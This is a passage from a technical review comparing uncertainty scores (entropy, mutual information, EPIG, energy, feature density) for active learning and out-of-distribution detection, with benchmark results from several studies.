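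where y is the candidate's label, y* is the target's label and I is their mutual information.

An ensemble can estimate the mutual information between a candidate's label y and a target's label y* without retraining. We multiply each member's probabilities for the two labels and average the products over the members, which gives a joint distribution of y and y*. The mutual information is zero if all members make the same prediction for the target, because the candidate's label then cannot change that prediction.

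To see how EPIG differs from BALD, suppose that one unknown bit determines every label in a rare group (1% of inputs). Another unknown bit determines the labels in a common group (60% of inputs), but 10% of those labels are wrong at random. The learner already knows how to label the remaining inputs. A label from the rare group reveals its bit completely, which gives 0.693 nats of information. A label from the common group might be wrong, so it gives only 0.368 nats about its bit. BALD therefore picks the rare group.

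EPIG reverses the choice, giving the common group the higher score. A label from the rare group gives 0.693 nats of information about any other label in that group, but the group contains only 1% of targets, so its score is 0.007. A label from the common group gives only 0.222 nats about another label in that group, because either label might be wrong, but the group contains 60% of targets, so its score is 0.133.

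The expected information about y* equals the expected fall in the entropy of the model's prediction for the target. For a Bayesian model under log loss, EPIG is therefore the model's estimate of expected error reduction. This estimate can be wrong if the members are a poor sample of the plausible models, and computing it requires a sample of the inputs the model will be used on.

### Several labels at once

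Retraining after every label is slow, so learners usually request labels in batches. The obvious method, taking the highest-scoring inputs, may select near-copies of one another. Paplhám and colleagues note that the information a batch of labels carries about the parameters is at most the sum of the individual scores, so the highest-scoring inputs need not form the most informative batch.

In an ensemble of four, members 1 and 2 are certain that input U belongs to one class, and members 3 and 4 are certain that it belongs to the other. U's mutual information is 0.693 nats. An exact copy of U has the same score, but its label adds nothing once U's label has ruled out one pair of members. For input V, members 1 and 3 give one class a probability of 95%, and members 2 and 4 give it 5%. V's mutual information is only 0.495 nats, but its label helps distinguish members that U's label cannot. The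 batch of U and V therefore has a joint mutual information of 1.188 nats, compared with 0.693 for U and its copy.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proposed BatchBALD in 2019 to avoid redundant inputs in a batch. BatchBALD builds the batch one input at a time, each time adding the input that most increases the joint mutual information between the batch's labels and the model's parameters. A copy of an input already in the batch therefore scores low. A batch of ten inputs with ten classes has ten billion possible combinations of labels, so for all but small batches, BatchBALD has to estimate the joint mutual information from a sample of them.

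Like BALD, entropy and margin sampling can fill a batch with near-copies of one ambiguous image. The main comparisons of uncertainty scores select the highest-scoring examples without correcting for this redundancy, so their results depend on both the score and the batch size.

### Which kind of disagreement helps

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman and colleagues tested whether the loss used to define epistemic uncertainty affects the choice of examples to label. They trained small networks on MNIST and on medical images of tissue and blood cells, using dropout to produce several predictions per image. In each round, they requested labels for the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty under log loss, Brier loss or zero-one loss. On all three datasets, the zero-one score gave the lowest error for a given number of labels, averaged over three runs.

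They attribute this to the kind of disagreement the score detects. In the earlier example, mutual information ranked input C above input D, while the zero-one score ranked D above C. If the goal is to predict the right class, there is more reason to label D, because the members predict different classes for it. This argument also depends on measuring success by the error rate, which is zero-one loss, as Hofman and colleagues did. A comparison by log loss might have favoured another score.

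Paplhám and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results offer some support. Nine of their methods have a different epistemic score for each loss. The zero-one score had a higher NAUC than mutual information for seven of these methods and a higher NAUC than the Brier score for eight. But only one of the seven leads over mutual information was larger than 0.01, and a typical method's results varied by about 0.008 between training runs.

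### Entropy against mutual information

Hofman and colleagues' main comparison includes only epistemic scores, so it doesn't show whether any of them is better than ordinary entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of score with ensembles of five small networks. On MNIST they started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and added five per round. Entropy and mutual information did equally well. The pairwise divergence, which the researchers had proposed as an improvement on mutual information, did worst.

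Random choice beat every score until the training set reached about 100 images. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that so few images leave the networks too unconstrained for their uncertainty to indicate which labels would help. This is a problem for active learning because, when only a few labels can be collected, choosing the first hundred well matters most.

The FashionMNIST experiment started with 1,000 labelled images and added 15 per round. Entropy beat mutual information and the other epistemic scores. Average entropy also beat them, although it is supposed to measure noise that more labels cannot remove. Random choice was about as good as the epistemic scores up to 1,500 labels and slightly better after that. Batches were small in both experiments, so near-duplicates within a batch are unlikely to be the main reason that mutual information was not the best score.

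The *probly* benchmark covers many more methods. It includes two tabular datasets. One describes capital letters by numerical features, and the other, RandomRBF, is artificial and has a million rows in five classes. The learner started with 1,000 labels on the letters and added 1,000 in each of ten rounds. On RandomRBF it started with 100 and added 100 in each of 15. The table gives the NAUC for three of the methods, followed by the single-network baselines.

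| | Letters, epistemic | Letters, total | RandomRBF, epistemic | RandomRBF, total | CIFAR-10, epistemic | CIFAR-10, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.783 | 0.857 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Dropout | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.655 | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Laplace | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.574 | 0.800 | 0.753 | 0.775 |
| One network, margin | – | 0.959 | – | 0.890 | – | 0.815 |
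| One network, random | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.794 |

On RandomRBF, total uncertainty beat epistemic uncertainty for 14 of the 15 methods with a separate result for each, often by a large margin, as the table shows. None of the uncertainty methods did as well as a single network trained on randomly chosen examples, and a single network with margin sampling did better still. An ensemble is usually at least as accurate as one network trained on the same data, so the deep ensemble's low score probably comes from the choice of examples to label.

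RandomRBF also has a pool of about 800,000 rows, and each batch was only the 100 with the highest scores. Obscure inputs and near-copies would do the most damage when so few rows are picked from so many. That could explain why choosing by uncertainty was worse than choosing at random, but the benchmark has no diversity-aware rule, such as BatchBALD, to test the idea.

*probly* concludes that no method beats margin sampling on the tabular datasets and that most do worse than random choice, but the results for the letters don't support either claim. Thirteen of the eighteen uncertainty methods beat random choice there when they used total uncertainty, and dropout scored slightly higher than margin sampling on a single network. For most methods, total and epistemic uncertainty performed almost equally well. The evidence that mutual information does poorly on tabular data therefore comes mainly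 from one artificial dataset.

On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network with margin sampling, mostly because ensembles are better classifiers rather than because of the uncertainty measure. An ensemble trained on randomly chosen examples already matched the single network with margin sampling. The deep ensemble had the same NAUC whether it chose examples by total or epistemic uncertainty.

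Paplhám and colleagues' results on the same dataset are similarly mixed. Under log loss, total uncertainty did better than epistemic uncertainty for seven of thirteen methods, worse for four, and equally well for two. For their deep ensemble, mutual information had an NAUC of 0.831 and entropy 0.826. The choice of method made much more difference than the choice of formula. The deep ensemble's NAUC stayed between 0.823 and 0.834 across all three losses and all three kinds of uncertainty, whereas the thirteen methods ranged from 0.623 to 0.831 with epistemic uncertainty under log loss.

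This is consistent with Hofman and colleagues' finding, because the zero-one score can be the best of the epistemic scores while total uncertainty does as well or better. Their finding and the success of margin sampling may have the same cause. The zero-one score is positive only if the members favour different classes, and it can never exceed one minus the averaged prediction's top probability, so high scores tend to occur near the boundaries between classes, where margin sampling also picks inputs. Labels near a boundary are most likely to change the predicted class, which is the only part of a prediction that affects accuracy.

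### Labelling by the true regret

In all these experiments the learner had to estimate its own uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues also tested selection based on the true class probabilities. They used datasets in which several people had labelled every image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the true probabilities. This let them calculate the current model's actual regret on each image in the pool and request labels for the images with the highest regret.

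Seven of the datasets came from DCIC, a collection that includes microscope images, plankton and tree species. The learner usually started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds. When it trained on the full spread of annotators' labels, choosing by the true regret gave an NAUC within 3% of random choice on every dataset. When it trained on the majority label alone, choosing by the true regret did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, margin or mutual information, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

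Training on majority labels is a poor way to reduce one common kind of regret, which arises when the network is confident about an ambiguous image. If annotators split evenly between two classes and the network gives one of them 99%, the regret under log loss is 1.61 nats, among the highest in the pool. Training should move the network's prediction towards an even split, but the majority label puts all the probability on one class. This may explain why choosing examples by true regret worked less well with majority labels than with the full spread of annotators' labels, though not why it failed to beat random choice with either.

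The true regret also looks worse when measured by NAUC than by final accuracy, which is what matters to a team that cares only about the final model. With majority labels, it had a lower NAUC than random choice on six of the seven datasets but a higher final accuracy on five. On the turkey dataset, for example, its NAUC was 0.809 against 0.817 for random choice, but its final accuracy was 85.5% against 82.9%. High-regret images seem to be poor training data for a model that has seen little data, but better later on.

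The result was different on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with several people's guesses at each person's age. Paplhám and colleagues trained a small network on fixed image features, starting with 100 faces and adding 100 in each of ten rounds. When they used the full spread of guesses as training labels, choosing faces by the true regret beat choosing at random for all fourteen methods. For the deep ensemble, the average error was 6.32 years with random choice and 6.12 with the true regret. The ensemble's own epistemic score did slightly better, at 6.09 years, and for ten of the fourteen methods, one of the method's own scores beat the true regret.

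With a single age per face, the true regret beat the method's own epistemic score for ten of the fourteen methods. But with the Laplace method, choosing by true regret raised the average error to 26.9 years, compared with 7.3 years for random choice. The true regret may work better on APPA-REAL than on DCIC because ages are ordered and the image features are fixed. If the network's estimate is too low for one face, it is probably too low for similar faces, and one label can help to correct them all.

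### Real noise and estimated noise

The same experiments test the original objection to entropy, that it wastes labels on noisy inputs. Paplhám and colleagues also requested labels for the images with the most true noise, meaning those on which the annotators disagreed most. On APPA-REAL, this was worse than random choice for all 14 methods. On DCIC, it was worse in 13 of 14 comparisons, which covered seven datasets and both kinds of training label. Houlsby and colleagues were right that noisy inputs are a poor choice for labelling.

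Paplhám and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, noise estimates (aleatoric scores) computed from the models' own predictions beat epistemic scores for nine of thirteen methods under log loss. Early in active learning, a model splits its probability between two classes largely because it hasn't yet learned where the boundary lies, and average entropy counts that uncertainty as noise. Consistent with this, Wimmer and colleagues saw average entropy fall sharply as their training set grew.

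So total uncertainty can do well even though the reasoning behind BALD is sound. Much of what the formula counts as aleatoric is ignorance that more labels would remove, and subtracting it discards useful information. *probly* similarly suggests that aleatoric uncertainty is high around decision boundaries and that labels there are useful. Entropy should do worse than mutual information where the noise is real and varies strongly between inputs. Depeweg and colleagues built three toy problems of that kind, and mutual information did better on two of them.

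### Poor estimates or the wrong target

These experiments used estimates of mutual information from a few networks or from dropout, so a defender of the measure could argue that they didn't really test it. *probly* acknowledges that an acquisition rule can only be as good as the estimate it uses.

Some of the evidence supports this. On RandomRBF, the gap between total and epistemic uncertainty was 0.226 for the Laplace method, 0.167 for dropout and 0.074 for the deep ensemble, which had the highest NAUC of the three. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble had no gap. Entropy also requires only a reasonable average prediction from an ensemble, while mutual information requires the spread around that average to be right too.

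Better estimation has also helped in regression. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, consider problems where the same input can lead to several distinct outcomes. Two models can then predict the same mean and variance but place the outcomes in different positions. Mutual information can detect this disagreement, which variance misses. The paper uses ensembles of networks that each predict a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions. The entropy of such a sum has no exact formula, so the method subtracts an upper bound on the networks' average entropy from a lower bound on the total entropy, which gives a lower bound on the ensemble's mutual information.

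On three benchmarks, only this score consistently matched or beat the others, which were random choice, predictive variance and two established methods. Guilhoto and colleagues also prove that mutual information approaches zero as the training set grows, if the model can represent the truth and its parameters converge to the correct values. Young's example, in which mutual information never falls, violates the second condition because data from one region give no information about the other. The experiments show that mutual information is better than variance for these problems. They don't show that the aleatoric part should be subtracted, because the baselines don't include total entropy.

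The true-regret experiments don fully answer the defender, even though they used the true regret instead of an estimate and the resulting labels were often no better than random ones. Mutual information is the expected regret, so it stays high wherever the plausible models disagree, whereas the true regret can be zero at an input where the model happened to guess correctly. Choosing inputs by a perfect estimate of mutual information would therefore produce different labels from choosing them by true regret, and nobody can compute such an estimate for a deep network.

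Paplhám and colleagues compared mutual information with expected error reduction on a small regression problem with one input variable. The model could represent the true function exactly, the noise level was known, and both scores had exact formulas. When each score was used to select 20% of the inputs, the two selections had at most about half their inputs in common. Since neither score had any estimation error, the difference came from BALD's objective, which is to learn about the parameters rather than to improve accuracy across the test data.

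## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Entropy outperformed mutual information more clearly in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection than in active learning, where it usually did at least as well. This is unexpected because mutual information measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree, and they should disagree most on inputs unlike the training data.

### Familiar and foreign inputs

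To test a score, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, mix new examples from that dataset with examples from another, and score them all. The usual metric is the AUROC, but a working detector needs a single threshold, so many papers also give the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of foreign inputs, then count the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, instead set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count the share of foreign inputs that also pass.

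The difficulty of the test depends on how closely the foreign inputs resemble the training data. For a network trained on digits, handwritten letters are "near" and boots are "far", and neither has a correct answer among the ten digits. A blurred 7 is still a 7, and the network may well classify it correctly, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it. Li and colleagues call the appearance of new classes semantic shift, and a change that doesn't affect the correct label covariate shift.

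Near datasets aren't always harder to detect than far ones. *probly* tested detectors on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A deep ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.849 on NINCO, a near dataset of objects outside those classes. It scored lower on two far datasets, with 0.825 on Textures (photographs of surface patterns) and 0.815 on iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). Its AUROC on SSB-hard, the other near dataset, was 0.717.

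### The ideal score

Suppose we knew how common every possible input was among familiar inputs and among foreign ones. If the two densities at x are p_in(x) and p_out(x), the ideal score is their ratio,

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about deciding between two hypotheses. Take a detector that flags every input with a ratio above t, and a rival that raises no more false alarms. The quantity p_out(x) − t·p_in(x) is positive wherever only the ratio detector flags x, and zero or negative wherever only the rival does. If we add it up over the first set of inputs and subtract its total over the second, the result can't be negative. In other words,

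extra detections − t × extra false alarms ≥ 0,

where "extra" means the ratio detector's rate minus the rival's. The extra false alarms can't be negative, because the rival raises no more than the ratio detector. So the extra detections can't be negative either, and no rival catches more foreign inputs. This holds at every threshold, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

The ideal score doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose we train two networks on the same images of digits, one to identify the digit and the other to classify it only as odd or even. The density ratio for the boot would be the same for both networks, but their entropies could be very different.

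Li and colleagues give an example with a single input variable. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the ideal detector flags everything above some value of x. Its AUROC is 0.921. Even so, a threshold that catches 95% of the foreign inputs also flags 36% of the familiar ones.

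Flagging inputs that are rare in the training distribution, instead of using the ratio, lowers the AUROC to 0.855 in this example, where it means ranking inputs by their distance from 0. An input at −3 is rare and would get a high score, although its density is about 3,000 times higher among familiar inputs than among foreign ones. Li and colleagues point out that if we model the familiar inputs with a normal distribution and flag whatever the model makes improbable, detection is best when the model's mean is infinitely far to the left. Such a model describes the familiar data very badly, but distance from its mean ranks inputs by x, as the ideal detector does.

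The ideal score also depends on which foreign inputs occur. If their mean were −2 instead of 2, the ideal ranking would reverse. A score computed from the training data alone can't be ideal in both cases, so it has to rely on an assumption about what foreign inputs are like.

### The case for mutual information

Using mutual information to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that the training data do not constrain the ensemble members' predictions on those inputs. The corners of MNIST images show how this might work. They are almost always black, which the network receives as zeros, so training barely changes the weights attached to those pixels from their random starting values, which differ between networks. When an image has bright corners, these weights affect the output, and the networks' predictions can diverge.

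The assumption can easily fail in the same example. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay would drive the corner weights towards zero in all the networks, so their disagreement would fade.

Smith and Gal also expected mutual information to raise fewer false alarms than entropy on ambiguous familiar inputs. Such inputs are a problem for scores based on one network's output. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and fit more than one label. Li and colleagues found that networks were much more uncertain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. The AUROC for telling these ambiguous photographs from out-of-distribution ones was only about 0.6.

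The best experimental support comes from Hofman and colleagues, who trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the epistemic scores from three losses. The table gives the AUROCs for their deep ensemble.

| Foreign images | Mutual information (log) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

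Mutual information performed best on all three datasets, and the scores ranked in the same order with dropout and with a Laplace approximation. Hofman and colleagues suggest that log loss helps because it penalises overconfident predictions. The zero-one score does badly because, as *probly* explains, the ensemble members predict the same class for most images, whether or not they resemble the training data. Those images all score zero, so the score can't rank them.

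*probly* repeated the comparison with its own networks, and mutual information again did best for almost every method and dataset. Its lead over the Brier score was larger on ImageNet. For the deep ensemble on NINCO, for example, mutual information scored 0.849 and the Brier score 0.787. With 1,000 classes, much of the disagreement may involve small probabilities, and the Brier score gives these little weight because it squares the differences between them.

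Hofman and colleagues' result supports mutual information over other epistemic scores, but their choice of scores leaves open whether an ordinary entropy would have done better.

### Entropy usually detects better

Schweighofer and colleagues compared epistemic scores with total and aleatoric ones, using ensembles of ten networks. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and tested each ensemble on the other three datasets and on LSUN, a set of scenes and rooms. Total or aleatoric scores did best on 15 of the 16 pairs of datasets, and an epistemic score did best only on Tiny ImageNet against SVHN. Two other network designs gave consistent results.

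Xia and Bouganis (2022) had already reported similar evidence for larger photographs in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five networks on 200 of the ImageNet classes and tested them on nine out-of-distribution datasets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes to colonoscopy frames and random noise. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Mean of nine datasets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
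|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |

Mutual information from five networks did worse than entropy from a single network. On iNaturalist, its false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was 90%, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy. Predictive entropy, which adds the networks' disagreement to their average entropy, did about as well as average entropy overall and slightly worse on iNaturalist.

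### Vague members can't disagree strongly

On many foreign inputs, each ensemble member spreads its probability widely. Such predictions can't differ much, so the higher their average entropy, the lower the maximum possible mutual information. Suppose a foreign image produced the predictions for input D in the worked example (0.6 and 0.4) and a familiar one produced those for input C (0.95 and 0.65). Average entropy would rank the foreign image higher, at 0.673 nats against 0.423, but mutual information would rank it lower, at 0.020 against 0.077. Xia and Bouganis saw this in their ensemble, where foreign images with high average entropy had quite low mutual information.

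ImageNet-O was the exception, and mutual information did best on it. The dataset consists of photographs unlike the training data, chosen because a trained network classified them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each ensemble member was more confident about these images, which allowed the members to disagree more. They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement revealed when models confidently copied an unfamiliar input instead of translating it. But ImageNet-O's images were selected because confidence fails on them, so the result doesn't show how common such images are.

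Mutual information also seems to have an advantage on moderately corrupted images. Schweighofer and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 ensembles on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Epistemic scores detected the corruption better than total or aleatoric scores at intermediate levels, and equally well at the highest. This may be because ensemble members remain fairly confident about a moderately damaged image but predict different classes, whereas severe damage makes them all uncertain.

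The amount of noise in the familiar data also matters. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that aleatoric scores did well because their datasets contain little noise. If an ensemble's predictions for familiar images are rarely uncertain, entropy wrongly flags few of them, and subtracting the noise, as mutual information does, helps little. Mutual information might do better where many familiar inputs are ambiguous, like the ImageNet photographs of several objects.

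### Does disagreement add anything?

Mutual information could be a poor score by itself and still improve detection when added to average entropy, but only if the ensemble's members disagree more about unfamiliar images than about familiar images with the same average uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with five-network ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities.

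Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but it was nearly identical when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or weren't statistically significant. The rise in disagreement therefore came almost entirely from the rise in the members' own uncertainty.

All their shifted images belonged to the training classes and differed only in where they came from or how they had been corrupted. Xia and Bouganis made a similar comparison with new classes and got much the same result. Among images with equal average entropy, only those from Textures had higher mutual information than the familiar ones, and the difference was slight. Predictive entropy also beat average entropy on Textures.

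These findings are hard to reconcile with the epistemic scores' lead on moderately corrupted images, although a difference of a few percentage points in disagreement might be enough to produce a small lead.

Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among an ensemble's members predicts how much a larger network would improve the prediction. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had almost the same overall Brier score. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same images. The members may therefore disagree on an image just because small networks handle it badly, whether or not it is unlike the training data.

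Ensembles detect inputs unlike the training data better than single networks do. Xia and Bouganis suggest this is because the members make different detection errors, so averaging their entropies cancels some of the errors, just as averaging predictions improves classification. This explanation doesn't depend on using disagreement between members as a score.

### A single network as the baseline

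*probly* nevertheless found that a deep ensemble's mutual information detected OOD inputs better than a single network's score, especially on the far datasets. The benchmark uses near and far datasets from OpenOOD, a widely used test suite for OOD detection. The table gives AUROCs for several of the methods. The credal wrapper and feature density are other ways to compute an epistemic score. The shared-body ensemble repeats training ten times for its last layer only.

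| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Shared-body ensemble | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
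| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Feature density (one network) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

On far ImageNet inputs, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.820 and the single network 0.779, whereas Xia and Bouganis found mutual information worse than a single network's entropy. The ensemble's lead in *probly* seems due in large part to a weak baseline. The single network's mean AUROC on Textures and iNaturalist was 0.779 in *probly*, compared with 0.892 in the earlier study. Mutual information performed about equally well in both studies, with an AUROC on iNaturalist of 0.815 in *probly* and 0.820 for Xia and Bouganis. The networks had different numbers of classes and different training, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

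Results with temperature scaling support this reading. The method divides a network's raw outputs by one number, fitted on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. This rescaling alone raised the single network's AUROC on far inputs to 0.803, closing more than half the gap to the ensemble. On near inputs, the rescaled network beat the ensemble.

The comparison also changes both the number of networks and the scoring formula. *probly* doesn't score the ensemble by its predictive entropy, which usually did better than mutual information in the other studies. Its result is good evidence that ensembles help detect far inputs, but not that disagreement is the best score to compute from them.

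The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so differences between their results come from the scoring formula. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of all distributions within those ranges. This score did better than mutual information on both familiar datasets, for both near and far inputs.

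Unlike mutual information, the credal score can pick out an input that leaves most members vague, as long as one member is confident. Suppose there are two classes, nine members give even odds, and the tenth gives one class a probability of 0.95. Mutual information is only 0.045 nats, but the credal score is 0.495. If all the members are vague, as for input D, the credal score is as low as mutual information.

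The members of the shared-body ensemble all use the same features, which leaves them too little freedom to differ. On CIFAR-10, their mutual information was no better than chance at detecting out-of-distribution images, whereas the deep ensemble reached 0.901 and 0.928 with the same formula.

### When the training set grows

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is unsuitable in principle for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. As a model trains on more in-distribution data, its posterior concentrates on fewer parameter settings, and in the limit its epistemic uncertainty vanishes. A score based on that uncertainty would then imply, they argue, that no input is out of distribution, even though an image of a boot is still unlike the training data of a network that has seen a billion digits.

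They illustrated the argument with a network trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed, trained a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

The argument is weaker for a detector that depends only on ranking, because scores can shrink without changing order. Bayesian linear regression is a simple case. With a flat prior, n training inputs and noise variance σ², the epistemic variance at an input x is

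(σ²/n)(1 + d(x)²).

Here d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean of the training inputs, so a given displacement adds more distance in directions where those inputs vary little. Training on a hundred times as much data from the same distribution would divide the variance at every input by about a hundred. This would barely change the ranking of the inputs, and therefore the AUROC.

Total uncertainty is more vulnerable to this effect because the noise term remains as disagreement shrinks, and increasingly determines the ranking. This may have happened in Li and colleagues' experiment, since they plotted the top probability of the averaged prediction, which combines noise and disagreement.

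Young's two-region example shows that epistemic uncertainty doesn't always vanish, either. Familiar data may never determine some of a deep network's weights, such as those attached to corner pixels that are always black. Li and colleagues' experiment left less scope for this because it treated only the last layer as uncertain.

Hofman and colleagues limit their claim in response to the criticism. Citing Li and colleagues, they accept that mutual information may work better or worse depending on the kind of distribution shift and on how researchers construct the out-of-distribution examples.

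Li and colleagues also raise a broader objection that none of these replies answers, and it applies to entropy as much as to mutual information. A classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. An ensemble trained on the same three classes could easily agree that a dog is a cat, and then neither entropy nor mutual information would flag it.

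Confident mistakes of this kind are common. Li and colleagues tested entropy and other output-based scores on 14 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar dataset. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

One of their examples is less convincing. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs for the same task. More than 95% of the SNLI pairs passed as familiar. But both datasets use the same three answers, so the model's confidence is a failure only if its answers are wrong.

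### Energy and distance between features

Other detectors use information that entropy and mutual information discard. Energy is computed from a network's raw outputs v₁ to v_K, before it converts them to probabilities:

energy = −log Σ exp(v_k).

Adding the same amount to every raw output changes the energy but not the probabilities. With two classes, raw outputs of (12, 10) and (3, 1) both give the first class a probability of 0.88, so their entropies are equal, but their energies are −12.1 and −3.1. The detector ranks the second input as less like the training data because its energy is higher. This ranking relies on the assumption that inputs unlike the training data produce lower raw outputs for every class.

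In Xia and Bouganis' experiment, the energy score from one network had a mean AUROC of 0.886, slightly higher than the 0.882 for the predictive entropy of a five-network ensemble. Choosing a better score for one network therefore helped as much as training four more. Averaging the energy over all five networks raised the mean AUROC to 0.902, the best result in their comparison. On similar ImageNet classes, however, average energy had a lower AUROC (0.776) than the ensemble's predictive entropy (0.797).

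Feature-based detectors use an input's features, the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. The Mahalanobis detector summarises each class by the mean of its training features and scores an input by its distance to the nearest mean. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), listed as feature density in the table above, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and flags inputs whose features have low density. It also constrains training so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs.

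In *probly*'s tests, DDU did about as well on CIFAR-10 as the deep ensemble's mutual information, using one network instead of ten. On far ImageNet inputs, DDU's AUROC of 0.798 was higher than the unscaled single network's. But on near ImageNet inputs, DDU reached only 0.681, compared with the single network's 0.777.

Li and colleagues investigated how much a better formula could improve feature-based detection. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. Such a classifier estimates the density ratio in feature space, so its performance approximates the best any detector could do with those features. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard set of new classes. It improved only slowly with larger networks.

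The detectors in use do worse than this because they lack information about which features matter. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average when Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given foreign dataset. But the directions chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. Here too, the best way to use the features depends on p_out.

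A more accurate density model doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class's features, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance, which describes how the features vary together, with a generic one. The model fit the familiar data less well, but detection steadily improved. Methods that combine features with raw outputs didn't consistently beat the simpler scores.

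### Training on foreign examples

If the ideal score depends on the foreign inputs, the direct remedy is to include some in training. Outlier exposure trains the network on both familiar and foreign examples, and teaches it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the foreign ones. The network thus learns to produce high entropy on foreign examples, which ordinary training leaves to chance.

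Shoeb and colleagues report how much this can help in detecting obstacles on roads, such as lost cargo or animals. Because obstacles cover only a small part of each image, they evaluate the detector's pixel scores using the area under the precision–recall curve. This summarises what share of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles as the threshold varies, and a perfect detector scores 100. Both systems in the table extract features with the same DINOv2 network and score pixels by entropy.

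| Obstacle dataset | Training | Precision–recall area | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Familiar images only | 42.7 | 4.3% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | With foreign objects | 81.5 | 1.0% |
| LostAndFound | Familiar images only | 36.9 | 14.9% |
| LostAndFound | With foreign objects | 85.4 | 1.2% |

Ensembles did badly on the same benchmarks. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, an ensemble's uncertainty score had a precision–recall area of 1.1 and flagged 77% of familiar pixels at the threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar ones. A single network's top probability had an area of 15.7 and flagged 17%. These are separate benchmark entries, so the base networks may differ. SegmentMeIfYouCan also includes night scenes and snow, which the training images lack. A detector has to flag unfamiliar objects while ignoring unfamiliar weather and light, but an uncertainty score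 may rise for both.

Outlier exposure can make a network less accurate. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new class, but not MNIST digits, which are very different from the photographs it had trained on as outliers. It was also less accurate than the first on familiar images, and more than ten percentage points less accurate on images with covariate shift. A network that learns to be unsure about a wide range of images can become unsure about unusual examples of its own classes.

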